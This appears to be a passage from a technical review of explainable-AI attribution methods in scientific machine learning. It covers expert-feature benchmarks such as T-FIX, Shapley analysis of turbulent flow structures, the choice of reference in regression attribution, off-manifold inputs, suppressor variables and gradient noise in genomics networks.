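FIXScore rates groups by whether experts would recognise them, so a high score does not mean that the network used them. Several methods in the table, such as square patches and watershed, form groups without using the prediction model. Explaining a prediction in terms of expert features therefore also requires a faithful attribution over the groups.

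### Explanations written as text

Language models can explain their predictions in words, so the explanations to evaluate are statements rather than groups of pixels. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) extended the benchmark to such explanations. It covers seven tasks, including the cosmic matter maps and supernovae, and adds the prediction of sepsis and cardiac arrest. Each task has a list of criteria that a specialist would use. One of the sepsis criteria is that an age over 65 makes a rapid decline more likely.

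A language model splits each explanation into separate claims, merges repetitions, discards claims that the input does not support, and matches the rest to the criteria. A claim receives 1 if it belongs to a group that fully captures a criterion, ½ if the match is partial and 0 if there is no match. The T-FIX score is the average over all claims. Havaldar and colleagues tested six models available in January 2026. Scores were mostly between 0.63 and 0.91 on the cosmology and psychology tasks and lower in medicine. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably improve the scores.

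Explanations that sounded more expert did not come with better predictions. With the plain prompt on the cosmic matter maps, GPT-5.2 scored 0.90 for its explanations and had a mean squared error of 0.060, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.77 but had a lower error of 0.035. Across all the tasks, most correlations between the two measures were weak or statistically insignificant. A model can mention clusters and voids because cosmologists do, even if it based its predictions on something else, and T-FIX does not test whether the stated reasons led to the predictions.

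The criteria also depend more on language models than their name suggests. OpenAI's o3 drafted them from a literature search, and the ten experts left about 90% of the draft unchanged. The draft may have been good, or the experts may have found it easier to approve a list than to think of what was missing from it. To validate the scoring, Havaldar and colleagues interviewed the experts, who largely agreed with the scores. The team also checked 35 explanations by hand, but the annotators were machine-learning students who co-wrote the paper.

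### Attribution over structures in a turbulent flow

Fluid dynamics offers a more direct solution because it already defines its units precisely. In flow along a wall, specialists look for regions called Q events, where the velocity departs strongly from its average both along the flow (by $u$) and away from the wall (by $v$). The usual definition requires $|uv|$ to exceed 1.75 times the product of the typical sizes of $u$ and $v$ at that height. In an ejection, slow fluid moves away from the wall, and in a sweep, fast fluid moves towards it. The other two types, outward and inward interactions, are less important in the standard account. Q events transport momentum, which specialists measure as Reynolds stress, and so contribute to drag.

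Cremades, Hoyas and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying regions of importance in wall-bounded turbulence through explainable deep learning*, simulated flow between two plates and trained a network on the results. From one velocity field, the network predicts the field a short time later with an error of about 2%. They then computed Shapley values with each Q event as one player, so a whole ejection receives a single score. This also makes the scores less dependent on the grid, since an ejection is still one ejection on a finer grid. The Shapley values divide up the prediction's error against the simulation, so a structure's score is its effect on the forecast's accuracy.

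Ejections received 75% of the total importance, partly because they are the largest structures, and sweeps received 22%. This matches what specialists expected. Per unit of volume, sweeps had 44%, ejections 42%, and the two minor types about 14% combined. Reynolds stress, the usual measure of importance, correlated with the Shapley values of whole structures, but the correlation essentially disappeared once both were divided by volume. Some small structures that carry little stress mattered a lot for their size. The team found a similar pattern in measurements from a water tank in which a flat plate was towed at a higher Reynolds number.

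This analysis could not give any credit to fluid outside the Q events, so the team repeated it on the tank data with every measured point as its own input and built new regions from the highest-scoring points. These regions overlapped the Q events by only about 70%. *Classically studied coherent structures only paint a partial picture of wall-bounded turbulence* (Cremades, Hoyas and Vinuesa, 2024) did the same for the full three-dimensional simulation. Around 60% of the volume of the high-scoring regions lay inside Q events. Close to the wall, almost 90% lay inside streaks, which are long bands of unusually fast or slow fluid. The overlap with vortices was much smaller, around 20% near the centre of the channel.

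### Whether expert units can reveal anything new

If experts choose the units, an explanation may only confirm what they already believe. The Livermore study is open to this objection because its editor controls only four attributes. If strength depended on a fifth, such as how the crystals stick together, no edit would isolate it. The team hoped that the edited images might reveal variations that the four attributes do not cover. But a scientist would have to spot such a change by eye and could not then vary it separately.

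The benchmark scores impose the same restriction. In T-FIX, a claim that matches no criterion receives 0, so an accurate explanation would lose marks if the model had based its prediction on a real but undiscovered property of the matter maps. This is reasonable if the aim is an explanation that a clinician can check quickly, but it makes the score a poor guide for anyone hoping to learn something new.

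The turbulence work shows that the objection is only partly right, because choosing the units in advance does not determine their scores. Q events were already well known in the field, but the finding that their importance per volume does not follow Reynolds stress went against the usual way of ranking them. The chosen units did hide the role of the fluid outside them, which the team found only by going back to single points. It seems better to attribute over points first and then compare the result with expert units, because any mismatch then becomes visible. Researchers can also look for features inside a network without labels.

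When an explanation highlights something that matches no known structure, experts still need familiar concepts to understand it. In *What explainable deep learning reveals about wall-bounded turbulence*, Reverte-Badillo, Cremades and colleagues (2026) studied the high-scoring fluid that belongs to no Q event, streak or vortex. They gave each point a surprisal, which is high when the change in velocity over the next moment is unusual given the velocity at the start. They computed it from the simulation, without using the network. The unexplained fluid was less energetic than the high-scoring fluid inside the known structures, but its velocity changes had higher surprisal. They then compared near-wall points outside those structures that had similar energy and distance from the wall. Points with high surprisal were about 11 times as likely to receive a high score as points with low surprisal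 in the slower of two simulated flows, and about 5 times as likely in the faster one. Inside the known structures, the factor was only about 1.3.

This gives the leftover regions a physical description, though a statistical one, and does not prove that they drive the flow. The scores measure contributions to a network's prediction error, which Reverte-Badillo and colleagues say are not causal influence. Integrated Gradients computes these scores relative to a reference of zero fluctuation, so any velocity component that equals its average scores exactly zero, just as the black pixels of the black cat do with a black reference image. The choice of reference therefore probably explains some of the method's bias toward energetic fluid.

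The main findings appeared in both flows, each with its own network, so they are less likely to be a quirk of one network. But the two networks share a type of architecture, a training task and an attribution method, so they could also share a bias. Researchers can check the findings without a network by disturbing a region of the simulated fluid, running the simulation again and measuring how much the later flow changes. Reverte-Badillo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Osawa and Jiménez that did this in channel flow and found that the influential regions were associated with sweeps and, near the wall, with fast fluid overtaking slow fluid. That agrees better with the Shapley values per unit of volume, where sweeps ranked narrowly first, than with the totals, where ejections were far ahead.

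## Explaining a predicted number rather than a class

The turbulence scores depended on the choice of a reference flow without fluctuations. Every attribution of a predicted number depends on a similar choice of reference, even if the user makes it unknowingly.

Users of a classifier can often ignore the issue because the question "why cat?" implies a comparison. For a yes-or-no classifier, a score of zero usually marks the boundary between "cat" and "not a cat", so the question means "why is the score above zero?" *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) defines a classifier's reference input as a neutral input that lies on this boundary.

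A predicted temperature of 15.4 °C has no class boundary to compare it with. "Why 15.4 °C?" could mean "why not 0 °C?", "why not 14.1 °C, as in the nineteenth century?" or "why not 15.7 °C, as in three years' time?", and each question has a different answer. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) therefore argue in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* that users should state the comparison as part of the question. They advise against applying methods designed for classifiers to regression without adapting them.

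One advantage of regression is that its predictions have units. If a network predicts a temperature and the scores add up to a difference in temperature, each score is also in degrees. A scientist can then say how much of a 1.3 °C difference in the network's prediction comes from each region. Rescaling can make any set of scores add up to the difference, but Letzgus and colleagues point out that the rescaled scores are unlikely to be the inputs' real contributions.

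### One product, five answers

In the earlier example $f = x_1 x_2$, a pressure of 3 and an area of 2 give a load of 6.

| Method | Reference (pressure, area) | Load at reference | Score for pressure | Score for area | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | (3, 1) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
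| Gradient | none | – | 2 | 3 | – |
| Input×Gradient | zero, built in | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

From the reference (2, 2), only the pressure changes. It rises by 1, and the derivative with respect to pressure is the area, which stays at 2, so pressure receives 2 and area receives nothing. From (3, 1), only the area changes, so it receives the whole difference. From (0, 0), both change together. The area grows from 0 to 2, so the derivative with respect to pressure averages 1, and multiplying by the pressure's rise of 3 gives pressure 3. Each answer is correct for its own reference. An engineer whose load has just risen from 4 to 6 wants the answer from (2, 2), where the load is 4.

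The gradient needs no reference because it does not divide a difference in load among the inputs. It shows that an extra unit of area would add more load than an extra unit of pressure, which the equal scores calculated with (0, 0) as the reference do not show. Input×Gradient treats the derivatives at (3, 2) as if they were constant from zero, so its scores add up to 12, although the load is 6.

Even a linear model needs a reference, as Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, point out. Scoring each input by its weight times its value assumes a zero reference. The general form is

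$$w_i\,(x_i - x_i').$$

Changing the unit of temperature can change its Input×Gradient score, because the method implicitly compares the input with zero. Suppose a model predicts $0.5\,T$ from a temperature $T$ in Celsius. At 20 °C the prediction is 10, and the temperature's score is also 10. With $T$ in kelvin, the same model is $0.5\,T - 136.6$. It still predicts 10, but the score is now 146.6.

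### Four references for one temperature map

Mamalakis and colleagues used a climate network to demonstrate the effect of the reference. Their data came from 80 runs of one climate simulator, which cover 1850 to 2100 and assume high greenhouse gas emissions after 2014. The runs share external influences, such as greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions, but differ in their natural fluctuations, such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Averaging the runs removes most of these fluctuations and leaves the warming that the external influences cause.

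The network received a map of yearly mean temperature from one run, with 10,512 grid cells, and predicted the global mean temperature for that year averaged over all 80 runs. To do this well, it had to filter out the fluctuations in the input map. A tiny network with hidden layers of eight and five neurons, trained on 70 runs, had an average error of 0.068 °C on the other ten.

The team then explained a single prediction, 15.4 °C for the year 2022 in one run. They used Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values by computing them for small parts of the network and passing them back to the input. For each reference, the two methods gave almost identical maps. Between references, the maps differed considerably:

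| Reference map | Network's prediction for it | Difference to divide up | Where the scores were largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | Northern Pacific and Southern Ocean |
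| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

With the zero reference, the explanation is essentially that the Earth is warmer than freezing because the tropics are warm. This was equally true in 1900, so it is of little use for understanding climate change. The Himalayas contribute little to this explanation, though they stand out when the reference is the nineteenth century.

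The run had a strong El Niño pattern in 2025, but the maps attributed little of the difference between 2022 and 2025 to the eastern tropical Pacific. The network had apparently learned to disregard El Niño, as it should. The maps also attributed very little to the high latitudes, although these had warmed a great deal since the nineteenth century. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that temperatures there fluctuate too much to be a reliable sign of global warming.

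The high latitudes are a reason to word the question carefully. The scores show which regions the network relied on to estimate the global value. Mamalakis and colleagues phrase the question as "which regions made 2022 warmer", which sounds like a question about the climate. If the scores answered that question, a region that warmed strongly should receive a large share.

The close agreement between the two methods may not carry over to other networks either. Mamalakis and colleagues attribute it to the simple network and the nearly linear task. In a linear model, both methods reduce to $w_i(x_i - x_i')$, so they must agree.

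Mamalakis and colleagues consider the dependence on the reference useful, since a scientist can use different references to answer several questions about one network. But when papers don't state the reference, which they say was typical in geoscience, two methods may seem to disagree only because their references differ. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, and they attribute many such disagreements to unstated choices of this kind. If a researcher tries several references and reports only the most plausible map, its plausibility is not evidence that the network works as expected. It is safest to choose the reference before looking at any map.

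### What zero means in physical data

A zero reference usually does little harm in photographs, where dark pixels are often background. In physical data, zero is a specific value. Zero rainfall and zero wind are real states that may matter to a forecast, while a surface pressure of zero would mean that the Earth had no atmosphere.

Input×Gradient and the basic rule of LRP always use a zero reference. Applied to raw rainfall, they therefore assign no relevance to regions without rain, even if the network predicted a drought because those regions were dry.

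Higgs and colleagues give an example from the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of chaotic convection with three equations. Its state moves forever around a butterfly-shaped set of points. The all-zero state is an equilibrium outside this set, so an attribution on the raw values explains the difference between the model's prediction and its prediction for a state the system never visits.

Most scientists standardise their data before training, by subtracting each input's mean $\mu_i$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The network then receives $z_i = (x_i - \mu_i)/\sigma_i$, and Input×Gradient becomes

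$$z_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i} = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\cdot \sigma_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = (x_i - \mu_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

The reference has moved from zero to the mean, although nobody chose a new one. If the preprocessing rescales each input to run from 0 to 1, the reference becomes that input's smallest value in the training data. Two teams that train equivalent networks on the same measurements can therefore get different heatmaps from the same method if they preprocess the data differently.

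The mean is usually a more sensible reference than zero, because the scores then show which departures from normal mattered. But the mean may not be a possible state either. The mean of the Lorenz-63 states lies between the two wings of the butterfly-shaped attractor, and an average over thousands of weather maps is smoother than the weather on any actual day. Higgs and colleagues suggest choosing a reference that fits the purpose of the explanation, such as the normal state for that day of the year, an earlier forecast, or another member of an ensemble (a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points). Even then, the states on the straight line between two real maps may be physically impossible.

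Higgs and colleagues explain that each LRP rule corresponds to a separate reference for every neuron, at which that neuron's output would vanish, rather than a single reference input. The basic rule reaches this reference by shrinking all of the neuron's inputs to zero. A rule that passes back only positive contributions shrinks only the inputs that push the output up, so the inputs that push it down never receive a score. In regression this can be a serious loss, since a forecast often depends on the balance between opposing influences. Choosing a rule therefore amounts to choosing a reference, although it looks like a technical setting.

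Another option is to average the results over many references. *Expected Gradients* does this for Integrated Gradients, usually with samples from the training data, so the scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction over the references. *FRInGe* (2026) cites work in particle physics in which averaging over background events, the uninteresting collisions, gave more meaningful attributions than a zero reference. Averaging makes the result depend less on any single reference, but the user still has to choose the set.

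For a neural operator, the reference is a whole field. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the prediction at one point changes when the actual input field replaces the reference, and divides that change among regions of the input. The scores form a density over space, which the user can add up over any region. Scores per cell shrink on a finer grid, but the total for a region stays roughly the same. The user still has to choose the reference field.

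### Explaining against a reference value

A user often knows the output they want to compare with but not an input that would produce it. An engineer may ask why a predicted strength is 60 and not 50 without having a particular powder of strength 50 in mind. Letzgus and colleagues (2021) therefore start from a reference value $\tilde y$ and explain

$$g(x) = f(x) - \tilde y .$$

They illustrate this with an auction in which the highest bid sets the price. Two bidders offer 1,100 and 900. Relative to a price of zero, both deserve credit, with Shapley values of 650 and 450. If the seller would not sell below 1,000, however, only the 100 above that needs explaining, and all of it is due to the higher bidder.

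Subtracting 1,000 from the output is not enough to obtain this answer. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients depend on differences between outputs, so subtracting a constant leaves the scores as they were, and they still add up to 1,100. The user needs a new reference input with an output of 1,000, and many pairs of bids would do, such as (1,000, 900) or (900, 1,000). For a temperature map, there are infinitely many. Letzgus and colleagues list two ways around this:

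- averaging over many such inputs, which takes more computation
- replacing $g$ with zero wherever it is negative, so that the original reference still works, though only if $\tilde y$ lies between zero and the prediction

LRP needs no reference input but has a similar problem. Subtracting $\tilde y$ only changes a constant in the last layer, and LRP does not explain that constant. Letzgus and colleagues propose two solutions.

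**Retraining.** The user trains a copy of the network to predict $f(x) - \tilde y$, mainly on examples whose outputs are close to the reference value $\tilde y$. The constant in the last layer stays fixed, because otherwise the copy could learn the shift just by changing that constant.

**Restructuring.** This method rewrites the last two layers without changing what the network computes. It subtracts a reference activity $\tilde a_j$ from the activity $a_j$ of each neuron in the last hidden layer, with

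$$\tilde a_j = \max(a_j - t,\, 0), \qquad \sum_j \tilde a_j w_j = \tilde y,$$

where $w_j$ is the neuron's weight in the output. The second condition fixes the level $t$. What remains to be explained is $a_j - \tilde a_j$, which is the neuron's activity capped at $t$, so strongly active neurons lose most of their influence and weakly active ones keep theirs.

A small network can compute the auction price as half the sum of the bids plus half the difference between them. One neuron holds the sum, 2,000, and another holds the difference, 200. For a reference value of 1,000, $t$ is 100, so both neurons are capped at 100. The neuron for the sum then accounts for 50 of the remaining 100, instead of 1,000 of 1,100. The difference between the bids, which decides whether the seller gains anything, accounts for the other 50, a much larger share than before.

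Letzgus and colleagues tested both methods on five small datasets with 4 to 13 inputs, where they could compute exact Shapley values as a standard. They also compared the methods with scaling the ordinary LRP scores down to the new total, which changes the size of the scores but not their order. Retraining reduced the average squared error by about 17% relative to scaling, and restructuring by about 22%. These gains are modest, and restructuring still had errors between 0.12 and 0.61, depending on the dataset and the reference value, on a measure where random scores get 1. The standard itself also depends on a choice, because the Shapley values were computed with negative values of $g$ set to zero.

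An example from chemistry shows both the benefit and the risk. The SchNet network predicted the energy needed to break a molecule into separate atoms. With a reference value of zero, LRP attributed much of the energy to the atoms, and the different bonds were hard to tell apart. The team then retrained the network to predict energy relative to the average energy per atom in molecules with only single bonds. In paracetamol, the double bond and the ring now stood out, as a chemist would expect.

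To test whether the explanations respond to a change in the molecule, Letzgus and colleagues stretched one carbon–oxygen bond in another molecule by 0.4 ångström. The retrained network's heatmap changed clearly at that bond, while the original's hardly changed. However, the two networks also predicted very different energy changes, 1.45 electronvolts for the original and 2.46 for the retrained one. Both had an average error below 0.02 on ordinary molecules, but the stretched molecule is unlike the relaxed ones they were trained on. The clearer heatmap may therefore describe only the retrained network. Letzgus and colleagues warn that retraining can introduce faults or conceal those of the original, and they recommend restructuring the network instead where its architecture allows it.

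Letzgus, Müller and Montavon (2024), in *XpertAI*, later avoided retraining for each reference value by dividing the output range into bands. With bands of 20, a prediction of 50 consists of 20 from the lowest band, 20 from the next and 10 from the third. The user explains each band separately and combines the explanations for the bands relevant to the question. For a network that rates red wine, price was the most important input for distinguishing an excellent wine from a bad one, but other inputs mattered much more for distinguishing it from a merely good one.

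In a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, the explanation for people above 77 gave the mouth a negative score, which the ordinary explanation did not show. The team checked this by replacing the mouth with that of an average, younger face. This raised the predicted age for many of the photographs, whereas replacing the eyes consistently lowered it.

### When scores cannot show the effect of a change

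A stated reference makes clear what an attribution divides up, but scientists often want to know what the network would predict if an input changed. Suppose two networks predict the strength of concrete. Both predict 30 megapascals for a mix without superplasticizer, an additive that makes wet concrete flow more easily, and 40 for the same mix with 10 kg of it. Network A's prediction rises steadily with the dose, while network B's rises to 50 at 5 kg and then falls.

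When the reference is the mix without the additive, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give the additive a score of +10 in both networks, because the scores must sum to the difference between the two predictions and only the additive has changed. But adding another kilogram would raise A's prediction and lower B's. Someone who sees only the +10 has to make the same guess about the effect of another kilogram in both networks, and will be wrong about one of them.

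Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorems apply to methods, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, that are complete (in the sense above) and linear, which roughly means that the scores for a sum of models are the sums of the models' scores. The models must also be able to bend the way network B does, and neural networks easily can. Under these conditions, inferring the model's behaviour from the scores can be no better than random guessing. For example, a rule that correctly identifies 90% of the cases in which the prediction would rise may also wrongly classify as rises 90% of the cases in which it would fall.

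Bilodeau and colleagues' theorems concern what a user can infer from attribution methods that satisfy two particular requirements. Sarpong and Commey wrongly summarise them as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorems show that the scores can mislead, but not that they do so for every trained network. If a network is nearly linear, like the climate network, the sign of a score and the direction in which the input moved from its reference do show how the output would respond. But the user can't tell from the scores that a network is nearly linear. In Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments with trained networks, common methods often came close to random guessing.

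The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorems do not limit its use for small enough changes, whose effect it measures by definition. It can still be misleading about larger changes. At 10 kg of additive, network B's prediction falls by 2 megapascals per extra kilogram. Extrapolating that slope back to zero additive gives 60 megapascals, but the network predicts 30.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. To find out whether another kilogram would raise the predicted strength, the user can run the network at both doses, without an attribution method. Replacing mouths and eyes in the age network was a test of this kind, as was editing the size of the TATB crystals. Attribution remains useful for dividing up a difference, for example to find how much of the 1.3 °C since the nineteenth century the network assigns to each region,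 because no single change to the map would show this.

Direct testing takes a lot of computation when there are many possible changes. Changing each cell of the climate map in turn takes 10,512 runs, which is easy for a network with 13 hidden neurons but not for a large weather model. Testing every combination of cells is infeasible for both. The user also has to choose physically plausible changes. Warming one grid cell by 5 °C while its neighbours stay the same produces a map that would not occur in a real atmosphere.

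## Inputs that cannot be changed one at a time

Most explanation methods treat inputs as if each could change while the others stayed the same, for example as if a single grid cell could warm by 5 °C in an otherwise unchanged atmosphere. A derivative does this by definition, and SHAP replaces some inputs while keeping the rest. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of Explainable artificial intelligence in Earth system science*, describe two other common methods that do the same. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the network on them, fits a linear regression to the results and uses its coefficients as the scores. Permutation importance shuffles one variable's values across the dataset and measures how much the prediction error changes.

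In scientific data, inputs rarely vary separately. Physical laws link wind to pressure, and neighbouring grid cells have similar values. Sometimes the encoding itself links the inputs, as in the usual encoding of DNA. Changing one such input alone produces an off-manifold input, one that could not occur in the real system or the training data. Training does little to determine a network's output on off-manifold inputs, so two networks that agree on all real data can disagree there by any amount.

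### Wind without its pressure pattern

Outside the tropics and well above the ground, air flows almost along lines of equal pressure. It does not run straight from high to low pressure, because the pressure force nearly cancels the Coriolis force, which comes from the Earth's rotation. Meteorologists call this geostrophic balance. They usually describe the pressure pattern by the height $Z$ at which pressure falls to a fixed value, such as 500 hectopascals, and the balanced wind follows from the slope of that surface:

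$$u = -\frac{g}{c}\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial y}, \qquad v = \frac{g}{c}\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial x}.$$

Here $u$ is the eastward wind, $v$ the northward wind, $g$ gravity and $c$ the Coriolis parameter, which depends on latitude. At 40°N, a slope of 100 metres over 1,000 kilometres corresponds to a wind of about 10 metres per second. *Learning more physically realistic dynamics in machine-learning based weather forecasting* (2025) compared this formula with the winds in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather used to train many forecasting networks, and found a close match over the northern mid-latitudes. Lowering $Z$ in one region without changing the wind therefore creates an atmospheric state that rarely occurs in the training data.

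Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, changed one variable alone in the input to Pangu-Weather, a network trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. Starting from the average winter atmosphere, they lowered the 500-hectopascal height by up to 100 metres over part of the north-western Pacific. After one hour, the network's forecast had a wind of about 5 metres per second blowing into the low. After three hours the wind had reached about 10 metres per second and turned clockwise, and after six it ran nearly along the height contours. Real air would adjust in roughly this way. Hakim and Masanam had expected a local change to cause an immediate global response, because nothing in the training prevents one, but the disturbance spread at a plausible pace.

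An off-manifold input therefore does not always produce nonsense, although the comparison was only qualitative because Hakim and Masanam did not run the same experiment in a physics-based model. An attribution from such a test would still be hard to use. The low lost 42% of its depth in six hours, partly because its energy went into creating the missing wind. A score for the height field would include this adjustment, which a forecast from a real, balanced atmosphere does not need. Hakim and Masanam could also judge the response because theory predicts what should happen, but theory rarely predicts how a model should respond to a micrograph with a blanked-out patch.

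Higgs and colleagues point out that Integrated Gradients and the usual form of SHAP evaluate correlated inputs off the manifold by construction. Early synthetic experiments suggest that this has a significant effect on attributions, but nobody has yet measured the distortion in realistic models of the Earth system.

### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose a network computes $f = x_1$ and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data, perhaps because two columns of a table record the same temperature. Both columns average 0, and today both are 4. Two kinds of Shapley values divide this prediction differently between the two inputs because they fill in a missing input in different ways.

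Independent Shapley values replace it with a value drawn without regard to the other inputs. With only $x_1$ available, the prediction is 4. With only $x_2$ available, $x_1$ takes random values and the prediction averages 0. Averaging over the two orders in which the inputs can arrive gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(4-0) + \tfrac12(4-0) = 4, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(4-4) = 0 .$$

Conditional Shapley values draw the replacement only from values that occur together with the known inputs. If $x_2$ is 4, then $x_1$ must be 4 as well, so $x_2$ alone already gives a prediction of 4:

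$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(4-0) + \tfrac12(4-4) = 2, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(4-0) + \tfrac12(4-4) = 2 .$$

The independent values show which column the formula contains, and the conditional values show which columns carry the information.

The independent values depend on the network's output on impossible inputs. A network that computes $11x_1 - 10x_2$ makes the same prediction as $f = x_1$ on every real input, so training data cannot distinguish the two. Its independent values are 44 and −40, while its conditional values are still 2 and 2. The large scores describe the formula correctly, and they would matter if one column failed. But they would confuse a scientist who wants to know what the network has learned about temperature.

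Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between independent and conditional values depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict who would default on a loan, then reset each applicant's highest-scoring inputs to their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster when the inputs were scored using independent values, because conditional values gave credit to inputs that the model hardly used. In another, they used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. Scoring with conditional values ranked more of the 40 near the top. The model was a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the rest, so spreading credit over the group helped to recover genes it had dropped.

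Conditional values can credit an input that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it still received a share of the credit. This can help reveal that a model relies on a stand-in for something its designers left out, but it would mislead someone who wanted a list of the model's inputs. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) likewise recommends independent values, which it calls marginal, for explaining the model and conditional values for exploring the data.

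### An input that only cancels an error

An input can matter to a prediction without carrying any information about the target. Suppose an outdoor thermometer reads the true temperature anomaly $s$ plus an electronic drift $d$. An identical thermometer sits in a box at constant temperature, so it shows the drift alone:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad \hat s = x_1 - x_2 .$$

The difference recovers the signal exactly, so a good network gives the boxed thermometer as much weight as the outdoor one, with the opposite sign, even though nobody could learn anything about the weather from the boxed thermometer alone. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) uses this pair of equations to introduce suppressor variables, which are inputs that are unrelated to the target but improve a prediction by removing noise from other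 inputs.

A suppressor can even receive a larger weight than the informative input. If the boxed thermometer picks up only a third of the drift, the network has to multiply its reading by three to cancel the drift. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes cases where the suppressor's weight is more than twice as large.

Conditional Shapley values do not solve the problem. Suppose the signal and drift are normally distributed with mean 0 and equal spread, and that the signal is 3 and the drift is 2, so the outdoor thermometer reads 5 and the boxed one reads 2. Shapley values that treat the readings as independent are 5 and −2. Conditional values use the best estimate of the signal, which is 2.5 from the outdoor reading alone, 0 from the boxed reading alone and 3 from both. The boxed thermometer's value is therefore $\tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(3-2.5)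 = 0.25$, and the outdoor one's is 2.75.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that such scores are wrong for the purposes people have in mind, because someone who learns that an input is important usually concludes that it is related to the target. They propose that a method should give a nonzero score only to inputs statistically associated with the target, and they list methods that break this rule, including the gradient, LRP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. In their medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to correct the reading, and a doctor who sees age highlighted may wrongly conclude that it is a risk factor. Removing inputs and measuring the rise in error would not expose the problem, since removing a suppressor such as age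 does make the prediction worse.

The opposing view is that the score correctly describes the model. Chen and colleagues hold that an explanation of the model itself should credit the inputs the model uses. The boxed thermometer is one of them. If it breaks and reads 10 degrees too high, the prediction falls by 10 degrees, and an operator whose heatmap gave the thermometer a score of zero would have no reason to check it.

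Haufe and colleagues question whether a model "uses" a suppressor at all, because its output is statistically independent of the suppressor. The output stays the same when the drift changes, since both readings move together and cancel, but it does change when only the boxed thermometer's reading changes. Much of the dispute comes from treating these two changes as the same.

Their strongest argument is that the network alone does not determine what a score means. Let $x_1$ be rainfall, $x_2$ evaporation and the target the water that a field gains. The best predictor is again $x_1 - x_2$, but evaporation now carries real information about the target. Only the data differ between the two cases, so a method that examines only the formula must give the same scores in both. The attribution therefore describes the network correctly, and the mistake is to read it as a finding about the target.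 A highlighted suppressor is useful to someone checking a model, although it does not prove a fault, but it would mislead someone hoping to make a discovery.

It is unclear how often this happens. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that various methods could not reject suppressors in simulated data, but notes that the effect in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

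One remedy for linear models is to score each input by its covariance with the model's output instead of its weight. The outdoor thermometer's score is then the variance of the signal, and the boxed thermometer's score is zero. Gjølbye and colleagues extend this to nonlinear networks with a method called PatternLocal. It fits a linear approximation to the network near one input, as LIME does, and then measures how real training inputs nearby vary with the approximation's output. Using the true label instead of that output would explain the task rather than the model. The method needs the training data, and it becomes unstable if few examples lie nearby. Unlike the weights, the scores also don't show what would happen if the boxed thermometer broke.

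Scoring inputs one by one against the target also misses inputs that are informative only in combination. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate this with the product of two coin flips worth 0 or 1. Their example does not quite work, because a first flip of 1 raises the expected product from ¼ to ½. It works if the flips are worth −1 or 1, because knowing one flip then gives no information about the product, while knowing both determines it.

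Martin and Haufe instead use causal knowledge. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood-sugar test for diabetes. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise blood sugar, so a high reading is weaker evidence of diabetes if the patient ate a heavy breakfast. Conditional Shapley values therefore give high carbohydrate intake a negative score, as if a large breakfast protected against the disease. Their method, cc-Shapley, computes what would happen if someone set blood sugar to a given level instead of observing it there. This removes the link between breakfast and diabetes, so the breakfast scores become zero. The calculation needs a diagram of which variables cause which, with no hidden common causes, so scientists who can use it have less left to discover about the system they are studying.

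### Gradients that no DNA sequence can reveal

The off-manifold problem is easy to see in DNA data because the constraint on the inputs is exact and simple. Networks for genomics usually receive each position of a sequence as four numbers, one each for the letters A, C, G and T. The number for the letter present is 1 and the others are 0, which is called one-hot encoding. The four numbers always sum to 1, so each position of a real sequence lies on a flat surface called a simplex.

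The network can do anything away from that surface without making a single error on real DNA. Adding $k(x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T - 1)$ to its output changes no prediction for a real sequence, because the bracket is always zero. But it adds $k$ to all four derivatives at that position. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, found that this arbitrary component appears as noise in heatmaps, and they remove it by subtracting the average of the four derivatives:

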